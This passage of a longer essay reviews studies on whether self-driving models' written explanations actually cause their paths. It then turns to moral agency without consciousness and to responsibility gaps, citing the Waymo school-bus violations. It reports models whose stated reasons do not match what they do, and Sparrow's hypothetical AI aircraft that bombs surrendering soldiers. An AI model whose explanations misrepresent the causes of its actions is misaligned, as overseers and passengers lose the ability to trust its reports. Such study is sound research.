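ORION's text still agreed with its changes of speed between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the obstacle. Alpamayo-1.5's text often agreed less with its changes of speed, because the model slowed early and kept generating text that said to slow down when the car was already crawling. Someone who checked only for agreement would have trusted the wrong model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and driving respond separately to the same images.

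The KAIST team found something similar with left and right. AutoVLA ended up on the side it had announced in 187 of 202 scenes, although changing the meaning of its text had little effect. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and the turn. Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the announced side in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, which is about what chance would produce.

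Bends in the road may have affected the Alpamayo figures. Manalu and colleagues judged left or right by where the path ended, and they describe no correction for curvature. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 60 metres in six seconds. If the road curves left with a radius of a kilometre, which a driver would hardly notice, the car ends up 60²/2,000 = 1.8 metres to the left by staying in its lane. If it also moves half a metre to the right to avoid a truck, it still ends up 1.3 metres to the left, which the method counts as a contradiction.

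*Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset, so the car may also be back in the middle of the lane by the time the path ends. Curvature matters much less for AutoVLA, whose "left" and "right" paths typically ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that many of them were real turns. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median endpoints were one centimetre apart. Bends in both directions should roughly cancel out in the medians, so this is some evidence against consistent nudging. But with only 155 scenes and roads of many shapes, the medians could easily be off by the width of a nudge. Measuring each path from the centre of the lane would settle whether the car nudged consistently.

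The experiments that edit the text avoid this problem, because both paths belong to the same road.

The results for Alpamayo-R1 also do not refute NVIDIA's 37% gain. That gain came from reinforcement learning, and Manalu and colleagues describe the version they tested as trained by imitation alone. Alpamayo-1.5 did receive reinforcement learning, and edits to its text had more consistent effects. The KAIST team says the two models differ only in this training, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger base model and more data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

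### Two verdicts on Alpamayo-1.5

Another study seems to contradict the finding that Alpamayo-1.5's text affects its path. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in recorded street scenes. The questions ask which things in a scene matter, and what would have happened if, say, a green light had been red. For example, when a car is going through a green light, a pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk isn't affecting it yet but would if she stepped out, while a van parked at the roadside has no plausible effect.

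The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5, which shares its language backbone, scored 36.9%. The researchers counted any answer they couldn't parse as wrong, so Alpamayo-1.5's low score may partly reflect trouble with the format. Across the 13 models, correct answers had almost no correlation with accurate paths (r = −0.1). This shows that a model can be good at one and bad at the other, but not whether a model's own explanation affects its path.

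Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's explanation with others that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and the path stayed the same. They repeated this with various inputs masked and still found no change. But they tested only one scene. The KAIST result is an average over 349 driving events, each run three times, so the path may not have shifted at all in some events, even though the average shift was half a metre.

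The teams also used different scenes. Chembu's team used nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, while the KAIST team used NVIDIA's own collection, which is in the format Alpamayo expects. The Uber experiment with the blocked lane suggests another explanation, that a conspicuous object can outweigh the text. That can't fully explain the result here, because the path didn't change under any of the masks.

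Chembu and colleagues present their single-scene test as an existence proof, and it does show that Alpamayo-1.5's text can fail to affect its driving. The other two studies show that the text often has some effect. These findings conflict only if the single scene is taken as typical.

### Changing the road

Researchers can also leave the text alone and change what the cameras show. If a model writes that it is moving right because of a stopped truck, removing the truck should change both the text and the path. Manalu and colleagues tested three models this way, editing between 104 and 164 objects out of the images for each. The new text never treated a removed object as still present, but the path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left while its path stayed nearly the same, which a bend in the road can't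 explain.

Foutter and colleagues tried to train a planner to be more consistent. The planner described the scene, justified a move, named a decision and then drew a path. A second network, called Pinocchio, judged five links in this chain, such as whether the justification fitted the description and whether the path carried out the decision. The researchers used its judgments as rewards in training.

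On drives recorded in Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of cases after this training, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths. The paths were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. Google's Gemini model scored the final results, and Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's labels, so the test favours the planner trained with Pinocchio.

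The researchers then used an image generator to add hazards, such as a falling cyclist or a fire, to 66 scenes. The new planner responded properly in both its reasons and its path in 7.6% of cases, and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 4.6%. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with 66 scenes that is about five successes against three. The low scores are more informative than the difference, since in more than nine cases out of ten each model did not both recognise the danger and react to it.

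Even a perfectly consistent chain would not prove that the reasons produced the path. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the network could compute its path in some other way and also write a justification that fits it.

### People explain themselves badly too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people are often wrong about why they did something. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Asked why, they mentioned things like the knit or the feel. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

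Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases draw on common ideas about why anyone would choose a pair of stockings, rather than looking inside themselves and finding the cause, so an onlooker would give much the same explanation. Alpamayo's training sentences also came from onlookers, and a model trained on them might sound right about its own driving because it draws on common ideas about why anyone would drive that way.

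In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden reported an effect they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

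Later critics think these results show less than they seem to. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position mattered. If they went along the row and tended to favour whatever they had looked at most recently, position affected only the order in which they looked. Choice blindness shows that people will explain a choice they didn't make, but their explanations of choices they did make could still be true. Johansson's team replied that the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs were hard to tell apart, which suggests that people may construct both in the same way. But Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found in 2013 that people noticed about 80% of the swaps if an interviewer first helped them recall how they had chosen. So people seem able to report on their choices better than they usually do.

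### What a false explanation shows

Philosophers did not conclude from the stockings study that shoppers never act for reasons. A shopper pointed to a pair because she wanted to answer the researcher's question and believed that pointing would do so. She was wrong only about why she preferred that pair. The driver outside the school also gave a false explanation, but she did slow for a reason, which was the police car. Likewise, an unfaithful explanation from Alpamayo-1.5 doesn't prove that nothing inside the model plays the part of a reason, though it is no evidence that something does.

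An explanation can be true without causing the act it explains. When a driver brakes for a child and later tells a police officer why, her explanation comes too late to have caused the braking. It is true because her belief that a child was there caused both the braking and the explanation. Davidson's theory requires that her belief and desire cause the act, not that her statement of them does. AutoVLA's text could be accurate in the same way, even though editing it has little effect on the driving. To find out, researchers would have to identify the internal activity that represents the child and show that it causes both the text and the braking.

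Under the strictest definition of faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues discuss, the road may affect the car's path only through the written reasons. No human driver would meet this standard, because drivers constantly respond to the road without first putting their reasons into words. Engineers who want to control a car through its text can reasonably aim for it, but it is too demanding as a test of whether a system acts for a reason.

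The road engineer can show that faithfulness isn't sufficient either. She adds a column to her wired spreadsheet that prints "steering left because the car is right of centre" whenever the correction is to the left and the offset is to the right, with a matching message for the other side. The message gives the true cause of the steering, and if she moves the car, the message and the steering change together. By most of these studies' standards, the spreadsheet's explanations are better than those of any of the driving models. But the spreadsheet doesn't want to keep the car in its lane or believe that turning the wheel will do so, so it has no reason, in Davidson's sense, for the message to report.

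## Responding to moral reasons: what moral agency adds and whether it needs consciousness

A driver who stops for a man at a crosswalk because a collision would hurt him is responding to a moral reason, whereas a self-driving car may stop only to avoid an obstacle. This difference seems central to moral agency, but one well-known test for moral agents does not take it into account.

### A test that leaves out the mind

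Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose a "mind-less morality", which sets aside whether a system has mental states or free will. On their view, an agent must be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules that govern these changes). Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe.

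A robotaxi is interactive because it brakes when a cyclist pulls out. It is autonomous if, for example, it waits behind a stopped van until an internal timer runs out and then looks for another route. But if its weights are frozen, it isn't adaptable, because the rule linking its observations to its movements never changes. The fleet meets all three conditions if the observer follows it for several months and counts the engineers who retrain its software as part of it. On this test, the fleet could be a moral agent even though none of its cars is one.

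Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold is a gap of 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist. If a fleet of self-driving cars makes 100,000 passes a day and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being too close, the chance of a week without a violation is less than 1 in 1,000, so almost any large fleet would count as evil. An observer could instead set the threshold on the yearly rate of close passes, but would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

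The road engineer could make her wired spreadsheet pass the test in an afternoon. It already responds to the camera, so she would only need to add a timer that straightens the wheel if no reading arrives for a second, and a macro that refits the regression line each night to the day's recordings. Under the test, the spreadsheet would then be an agent, and it would be good or evil depending on how far she allows it to drift from its lane.

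Floridi and Sanders distinguish being the source of good or evil, which they call accountability, from being responsible for it. In one of their examples, people praise a search-and-rescue dog for saving lives, but the dog isn't morally responsible because it treats the search as a game. They still call the dog a moral agent. If a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, neither the dog nor the spreadsheet is one, so the disagreement is partly about what "moral agent" means.

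Critics also doubt that the three conditions pick out agents, so the dispute isn't only about a word. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, objects that an octopus's tentacles meet them too. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between people and computers. It also criticizes Floridi and Sanders for not exploring what happens to a designer's responsibility when a system can change its own programming.

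Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, replied in 2006 that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She starts from a traditional account with five conditions, and thinks a computer's behaviour meets four of them, such as having an effect on someone it may help or harm. She thinks it cannot meet the fifth, which concerns mental states. Even if we could describe a computer as having mental states, she argues, it would not have intentions to act, which arise from an agent's freedom.

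Johnson distinguishes computers from rocks and weather. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian was on that street because people designed it to carry passengers and sent it out, whereas a falling icicle serves nobody's purpose. She thinks designers, users and the things they use all contribute to an action, so moral evaluation should cover all three. In the Santa Monica crash, it would cover the engineers' decisions about how the car should drive past schools, how the software carried them out, and the company's decision to run the service there.

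That advice is useful whether or not cars are moral agents. Her argument that they are not depends on the claim about freedom. A compatibilist could ask why an intention has to come from a kind of freedom that no machine can have, and the argument would then depend on what intentions require.

### Four capacities

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives a stricter account that doesn't depend on this kind of freedom. She thinks a moral agent needs at least four capacities.

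The first requirement is intentional action, which comes from beliefs, desires and intentions and goes beyond the minimal agency of a bacterium. The second is having moral concepts, which toddlers lack even though they act. A moral agent doesn't need a correct moral theory, but it must be able to use concepts such as wrongness and pain flexibly.

The third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, has several parts. The driver at the crosswalk has to notice that the man might be hurt, treat this as a reason not to drive on, and be able to change what she does because of it. A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. Semler mentions someone who knows that causing pain is wrong but has trouble telling from people's faces when they are in pain. The fourth capacity is moral understanding, grasping why the reasons count. Someone who followed a moral rulebook might respond correctly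 to every reason in it without understanding why any of them counts.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of reasons-responsiveness in a 1998 book. They distinguish receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to act on them. For moral responsibility, they require much more receptivity than reactivity. A responsible person must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and some of those reasons must be moral. A driver who saw one child at the kerb as a reason to slow down, but not two, would not meet this requirement. Reactivity requires only that the same way of deciding would lead a person to act on a good reason to do otherwise in some possible situation.

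They keep the second requirement weak so that people don't escape blame through weakness of will. Suppose a driver speeds past a school although she knows she shouldn't. She would slow down for a police car, so she can act on reasons, and it is her fault that she ignores this one. Alfred Mele objected with the case of a man whose fear of going outside is so strong that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. He reacts to one reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing his daughter's wedding.

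A self-driving car looks like the reverse of the weak-willed driver. It reacts reliably to whatever its software is built to give weight to, but it is hard to show that it recognises anything as a reason. Semler warns that even a machine that did recognise moral reasons might fail to act on them if its training goals conflicted with them, much as an addict may fail to act on his own judgement.

### What the car notices at a crosswalk

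Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), compares several machines by what they can detect. A robot vacuum cleaner avoids people's feet, but it would avoid a chair leg in the same way. A driverless car does better because its designers built it to identify people and protect them. But it still detects only a few of the things that matter morally, and would miss an injustice, for example.

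MedEthEx, an experimental program for medical dilemmas, learned from an ethicist's verdicts how to balance respect for a patient's choices against doing good and avoiding harm. But someone has to estimate how strongly each duty applies in each case and enter the estimates, because the program could not work them out by observing patients. A self-driving car can detect the man at the crosswalk without such help, but it may have no way to represent any duty to him beyond not hitting him.

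A system can notice the man without treating harm to him as a reason. Semler argues that current AI systems at best act in accordance with moral reasons, not for them. Her main example is ChatGPT, which learned to avoid sexist answers partly because human raters ranked them low. If the raters had ranked them high, it would produce them. She compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

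Similarly, a car that learned from recordings wouldn't stop at crosswalks if the recorded drivers had never stopped. That alone doesn't show that the car isn't responding to harm, because a woman whose parents had taught her to ignore pedestrians might ignore them too. The man with the joke is different because of what he cares about now. If the women left the room, he would tell it. The comparable test for a car is to separate harm from whatever the car learned to avoid and see which one it responds to.

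Semler responds to the point about upbringing that children first learn from praise and scolding but later become able to question what they learned. She doubts that systems trained on patterns and human ratings can acquire this ability. This resembles the earlier contrast between a driver who reconsiders her priorities and a car whose engineers reconsider its priorities for it.

In her paper, Semler says that an agent recognises a reason if a piece of information features as a reason when the agent evaluates possible actions. A car whose cost function penalises injuring people seems to do almost exactly this. Semler can reply that acting for a reason also requires a belief that the man would be hurt and a desire that he not be, and in her thesis she denies that existing AI systems have beliefs or desires. On that view, the car lacks the first capacity, however it behaves at crosswalks.

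She also wants a moral agent to respond to moral reasons because they are moral. This requirement would be too strict if the agent had to label the reasons as moral. Nomy Arpaly, whose work Semler draws on, discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck deserves credit because he responds to what makes the act right. Similarly, a car wouldn't need the word "moral", but it would need to respond to the man's being hurt and not merely to his shape.

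### Changing the scene

Researchers could look for this by changing the scene at the crosswalk. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on while the man is waiting to cross. A considerate driver would now pull over instead of stopping in the lane to let him go first, because somebody in the ambulance may be dying. If the car also pulled over, it would be only weak evidence, since traffic law generally requires it and engineers can program the rule directly.

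It would be better to consider a case that no rule covers. An ordinary car comes up behind another, and its driver shouts that his daughter can't breathe. He has no siren and no legal priority, but most drivers would make room for him. A self-driving car that made room, with no rule for such cases and nothing similar in its training data, would come much closer to treating harm as a reason.

Suppose a police officer waves the car through while the man waits at the kerb. The man's priority at the crosswalk is a convention that the officer can suspend, so the car should go. But if he hasn't seen the officer and steps out, the car should stop again, because no officer can make it acceptable to run him over. Psychologists distinguish conventional rules from moral ones in roughly this way, and Semler thinks anything with moral concepts must at least be able to tell them apart.

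A car could pass both versions of the officer test without any moral concepts. Its engineers might give it one penalty for ignoring a pedestrian's priority, which an officer's signal cancels, and a much larger penalty for hitting the pedestrian, which always applies. They could set penalties this way for almost any case they anticipated.

Evidence that a car responds to moral reasons would have to come from cases its designers hadn't anticipated, especially ones where the usual signs of harm are missing or misleading. A driver who sees a cardboard box in the road may steer round it or drive over it. If a boy on the pavement shouts that his little brother is hiding inside, she brakes as hard as she can. A car that had learned only to avoid person-shaped objects would not respond to his warning. Researchers could also check whether the car's internal representation of an injury affects its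 braking.

Fischer and Ravizza's demand for a pattern helps here, because one success could be luck. If the car stopped for the hidden brother but not for a hidden sister, nobody would think it understood why the box mattered.

Current driving models are far from passing such tests, since those that Foutter and colleagues tested mostly failed to respond properly even to hazards such as a falling cyclist. If a model misses the cyclist, researchers can't tell whether it would have cared that he was hurt.

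### Understanding why it would be wrong

To say what moral understanding involves, Semler uses a list of six abilities from the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills. Applied to the crosswalk, someone who understands why it would be wrong to drive on can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it would be wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that it would be wrong from the fact that the man would be hurt;
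4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as opening a car door in front of a cyclist;
5. give the right explanation when told only that driving on would be wrong;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case too.

The last three abilities are the hardest to fake, because an explanation memorised for the crosswalk won't help much with the car door. The engineer's spreadsheet has none of the six. It can print the cause of its steering but can't do anything else with it. Driving models that write text do slightly better, but they learned to explain manoeuvres. A sentence such as "stop because a pedestrian is crossing" doesn't explain why hitting the pedestrian would be wrong.

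Language models can produce all six kinds of answer. Semler doubts that the models understand these answers, because studies found that they often dropped correct answers when a user pushed back with a bad argument, and did badly on problems that took several steps. Those studies date from 2024 or earlier, and models have since improved so much at reasoning that the results are weak evidence about current ones. Kilov and colleagues found newer models fairly hard to distract.

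Installing a language model in a car would not by itself give the car moral understanding, even if the model had all six abilities. The model might explain well why hitting pedestrians is wrong while another network drove the car without using the explanation. Similarly, the reasons some driving models write have little effect on the paths they take. Understanding matters to moral agency because it can guide what the agent does, so the network that understands would have to influence how the car drives.

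Hills's list may also be too demanding. Paulina Sliwa argues that it confuses having moral understanding with being able to articulate it. On her view, understanding is knowing right from wrong, and people sometimes know that an act is wrong without being able to say why. This seems right about an inarticulate driver who is always careful around children. But Sliwa's view makes understanding harder to test for in a machine, because careful driving reveals the driver's knowledge, yet a well-designed machine would drive the same way without any knowledge.

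### Whether any of this requires feeling

Hills doesn't include feeling among these abilities, but many philosophers think that a moral agent must be phenomenally conscious, meaning that it has subjective experiences such as the pain of stubbing a toe. Access consciousness, by contrast, requires only that a system can use the content of a state in memory, reasoning and so on. Semler thinks a moral agent clearly needs access consciousness but denies that it needs phenomenal consciousness.

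Semler's main device is the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works just as a person does but feels nothing. It screams and pulls its hand away from a hot stove but feels no pain. If the zombie harmed someone, it could explain why it had acted wrongly and offer compensation. Semler finds it hard to see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible.

Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Semler mentions this view without answering Himma by name, but some of her points bear on it. People press the brake without being aware of it. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any desire for it. If Semler is right, the mental states behind intentional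 action need not be felt.

This is convincing about beliefs and everyday desires but less so about deliberation. The lorry driver who "comes to" after miles on the road acted without awareness, but he wasn't deliberating, whereas the driver who spent an evening rethinking how she passed cyclists was aware of her thinking throughout. Semler also points out that people can reason with detachment and reach a decision while feeling nothing in particular. Himma could answer that detached thinking is still conscious thinking. To make progress, someone would have to show what experience adds to deliberation beyond making information available for reasoning.

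Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". As Semler reports her argument, algorithms cannot respond to reasons or be autonomous because they cannot feel. A moral agent has to "feel the pull" of its reasons. When we consider doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves us.

Semler replies that Véliz describes how people usually make moral decisions, not how anyone must make them. If we learned that a woman's careful decisions had involved no feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she had been ignoring the reasons. Feelings can also make people behave worse. Semler cites Ronald Arkin's claim that robotic weapons might act more ethically than soldiers because they would not be frightened or frustrated. She makes a similar reply to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who suggested that moral judgement might require a felt quality. She says that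 if their worry is that nobody can codify morality, the problem concerns programming rather than consciousness.

She also argues that a being without feelings could be motivated to do right, since it could desire that others be well off. Most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, so some moral motives must aim at something else. But a motive can involve feeling without aiming at it. A father who runs into the road after his son is terrified, but he is trying to save his son, not to feel better. So the failure of that theory doesn't show that moral motivation is possible without feeling.

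Véliz's more modest fallback position is that a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, but doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain. Semler doubts that such limited experience is enough. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach anyone what depression is like, and a person who said it did would deserve criticism. Nobody can imagine how an octopus feels when it suffers, but we can understand why it is wrong to hurt one. Semler thinks we understand this by knowing that a being is suffering and how badly, without knowing how its suffering feels.

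She admits that everyone in her examples has felt something, and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. The closest human evidence may come from people born unable to feel physical pain. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported in 2006 that twelve such patients recognised pain in people's faces about as well as other people do. The patients tended to underrate the pain of an injury when they could not see or hear the victim react, but patients with more emotional empathy judged it more accurately. So people can learn a good deal about physical pain without feeling it, but these patients seem to have relied partly on other feelings, which a car would not have.

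Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp the concept "morally wrong" without experiencing moral emotions such as guilt and indignation. He compares this concept to the concept of red. A blind woman with a device that reads out the frequency of light could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people do. But she would not grasp why certain colours seem cheerful or calming, because that depends on how they look.

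Semler answers that this sets the standard too high, since a blind woman can surely have the concept of red even if she misses part of it. She can also learn that blue calms people, and work out that red may suggest anger because blood and fire are red. Rodogno adds that children need emotions to acquire moral concepts. Semler accepts that emotions matter in human moral learning, but thinks another kind of learner might acquire moral concepts from examples and definitions.

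The reply works if the missing part of "wrong" is like the missing part of "red", an enrichment the blind woman can do without. Rodogno's supporters will say it is more like the missing part of "funny" for someone who has never been amused. He could learn which jokes make people laugh and predict the next laugh quite well, but we might hesitate to say he knew what being funny was. "Wrong" seems to fall somewhere between "red" and "funny", because much of what makes an act wrong depends on facts about injury and broken promises that anyone can learn.

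The zombie example doesn't settle the disagreement. A zombie by definition uses moral concepts and explains its acts exactly as a person does, so if zombies are possible, those abilities don't require feeling. Véliz and Rodogno think that real understanding takes more than those abilities and that the zombie lacks it. Semler claims only that they bear the burden of explaining what a small amount of experience adds that knowledge of other people's pain does not. She also grants that her argument won't persuade philosophers who base responsibility itself on emotions.

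### Psychopathy and autism

Both sides look for evidence in people whose empathy is unusual. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what another person feels, and affective empathy is the tendency to feel something similar. According to the research Semler discusses, people with psychopathy often have good cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people tend to show the opposite pattern. Both groups vary widely, so these are averages at best.

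Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that empathy isn't necessary for moral agency, because autistic people can lack it and still deliberate carefully about right and wrong. Elisa Aaltola drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 2014. If autistic people are moral agents and have affective empathy, and people with psychopathy are not moral agents and lack affective empathy, then moral agency may require affective empathy. Affective empathy involves feeling, so a machine without consciousness could not have it.

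Semler offers two other explanations. People with psychopathy may be moral agents who behave badly because they understand the rules but don't care enough to follow them. Or they may fall short of moral agency because many of them have trouble planning and controlling their own behaviour. Either way, their lack of affective empathy would not disqualify them.

Experiments on whether people with psychopathy can tell moral rules from conventional ones have given mixed results. In 1995, James Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten others and found that the psychopathic group drew the distinction poorly. They tended to treat breaches of convention as moral wrongs, perhaps to make a good impression. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues made this strategy harder to use by telling 109 prisoners in advance how many of the listed acts people regarded as morally wrong. Prisoners' overall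 psychopathy scores then did not predict how well they sorted the acts. This supports Semler's suggestion that at least some people with psychopathy know the difference but aren't moved by it.

None of this evidence can show whether a being with no experience at all could be a moral agent. People with psychopathy feel pain, boredom and anger, even if another person's distress doesn't move them, so they have the minimal experience that Véliz requires, and their failings can't come from lacking it. The evidence bears only on whether one kind of feeling is needed. It also suggests that engineers could build a system that identifies every moral consideration correctly and still gives those considerations almost no weight.

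### Moral agents that feel nothing

Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that a moral agent could lack consciousness, but that if someone built one, people would still have good reason to keep some decisions for human beings. She assumes that such a machine would not be a moral patient, because it would have no feelings. It could then wrong us without our being able to wrong it, which may already be true of companies.

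The thesis version of the argument compares a mechanic with a military commander. A woman asks a mechanic to move her car up the queue so she can get home to a sick cat. She needs someone to weigh her request fairly against other customers' requests, and a machine that was a moral agent could do that. A commander must decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her. Even if a machine would make the same decision for the same reasons, Semler thinks the soldier is owed a commander who can share her loyalty and feel how serious it is to send her.

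She reaches a similar conclusion about juries, since jurors should be the defendant's equals and a machine could never stand trial under the same conditions. A machine might be good enough to replace a doctor for a single screening, but a patient facing years of treatment may want a doctor who can care about them.

The lack of feeling would also change how people could hold the machine responsible. It could admit fault, pay compensation and change its behaviour, but it could not feel guilty. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that companies can have something that plays the same role as guilt, including a disposition to make amends and to correct whatever led to the offence. Semler accepts this but thinks that after an oil spill, people also want somebody to feel terrible about it. Punishing a machine would also be strange. If nothing we did could harm it, we could wipe its memory for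 an offence it hadn't committed, and the only objection would be that this was useless or bad for someone else.

Some of this depends on her assumption that only conscious beings can be moral patients, which a minority of philosophers reject. If a machine could have interests without experience, wiping its memory might wrong it after all. But the machine still couldn't feel guilt or affection, so the argument about the commander would hold.

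A robotaxi is mostly like the mechanic. Its passengers need it to drive well and take proper account of the people on the road, and few of them want a relationship with it. But if it injures a child, the family may want more from it. Even if the car met all of Semler's conditions for moral agency, it could truthfully tell them that it was at fault, but not that it felt sorry.

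## Answering for the outcome: who is responsible when the car decides

In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around the front of a school bus that was letting children off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. In one case, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. At least five of the 19 cases came after Waymo updated its software to prevent such violations.

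Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA in December 2025, covering 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was new software, which the whole fleet had been running since 17 November. The update didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, according to a preliminary NTSB report, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

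The remote assistant made an identifiable mistake. In most of the earlier cases, it is harder to say whose mistake it was, because no engineer decided to pass a bus and the passengers weren't driving.

### Two arguments for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when blame seems due for a harm but no person or institution is an appropriate target for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), the best-known early argument that machines create such gaps, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary product, the instructions pass control from the maker to the user. If a woman burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

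A machine that learns while in use may be outside the control of both its manufacturer and its operator. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. It also couldn't have removed all such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

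Matthias contrasts the lift with a conventional program, whose programmer can read every line and is rightly responsible for its errors. A trained neural network falls between the two, since nobody can read what it has stored but engineers can still test it. If the network keeps learning in use, the test results become less reliable, because the system may have changed since the tests were run.

A Waymo car is closer to the trained network than to the lift. Waymo retrains and tests its software before releasing it to the fleet, so engineers can run a new version through thousands of simulated encounters with school buses. They can't foresee every mistake, but Matthias's strongest reason for a responsibility gap doesn't apply.

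In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they never encouraged. Sparrow argues that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft out, but if it really chose its own target, blaming her would hold her responsible for a decision she didn't control.

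The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that holding someone responsible means treating them as a proper target of punishment or reward, and that punishment must make its target suffer. We could lock the aircraft in a hangar or damage it, but this would be punishment only if we would owe the aircraft compensation on learning that a different one had dropped the bomb. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

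Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too young to be blamed. But if a system has little or no autonomy, responsibility stays with whoever put it in place.

A robotaxi is probably not autonomous enough to relieve people of responsibility for what it does. Sparrow excuses the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon only if the weapon acts on ends that are in some sense its own, and a Waymo car has shown no sign of having its own reasons for passing a bus. If the weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is hard to predict, Sparrow says the commander remains responsible for the decision to fire, much as she would if she fired long-range artillery knowing that some shells would land off target.

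Sparrow also relies on the principle that, in war, we owe it to our enemies that someone can answer for their deaths. That principle doesn't obviously apply to road deaths. When a driver with no history of heart trouble has a heart attack and kills a cyclist, people grieve without concluding that nobody should have been allowed to drive. But Sparrow accepts isolated accidents in war too, and objects to weapons for which typically no one can be held responsible. A company whose cars regularly killed people without anyone having to answer for the deaths would face a similar objection.

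### Why a faulty spreadsheet leaves no gap

Suppose a hospital uses a spreadsheet to convert a child's weight into a dose of medicine. Someone types 1.5 instead of 0.15, and a girl receives ten times the right dose. Investigators find the wrong coefficient and ask who entered it and who should have checked it. Even if they can't prove who it was, nobody would think the spreadsheet had created a new problem for moral philosophy.

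Learning doesn't fully explain the difference between this spreadsheet and a self-driving car. The coefficient might have come from a regression on old records, some with weights in pounds instead of kilograms. Nobody would then have chosen the wrong number, but we would still ask why nobody had tested the sheet on a case with a known answer. If a macro refitted the line every night, the coefficient that harmed the girl might be one that nobody had seen. This is a small version of Matthias's lift, yet most people would blame whoever let a formula set children's doses without anyone checking it.

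Matthias replies that checking is sometimes impossible. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no specialist. If a specialist were available to check the results, the area wouldn't need the program. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible for the program's mistakes. Someone decided that an unchecked diagnosis was better than none, and may have been right.

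Autonomy doesn't fully explain the difference either. If the hospital connects the spreadsheet directly to a drug pump, it removes the nurse who might have caught an absurd dose. That gives us a reason to blame whoever decided to remove her.

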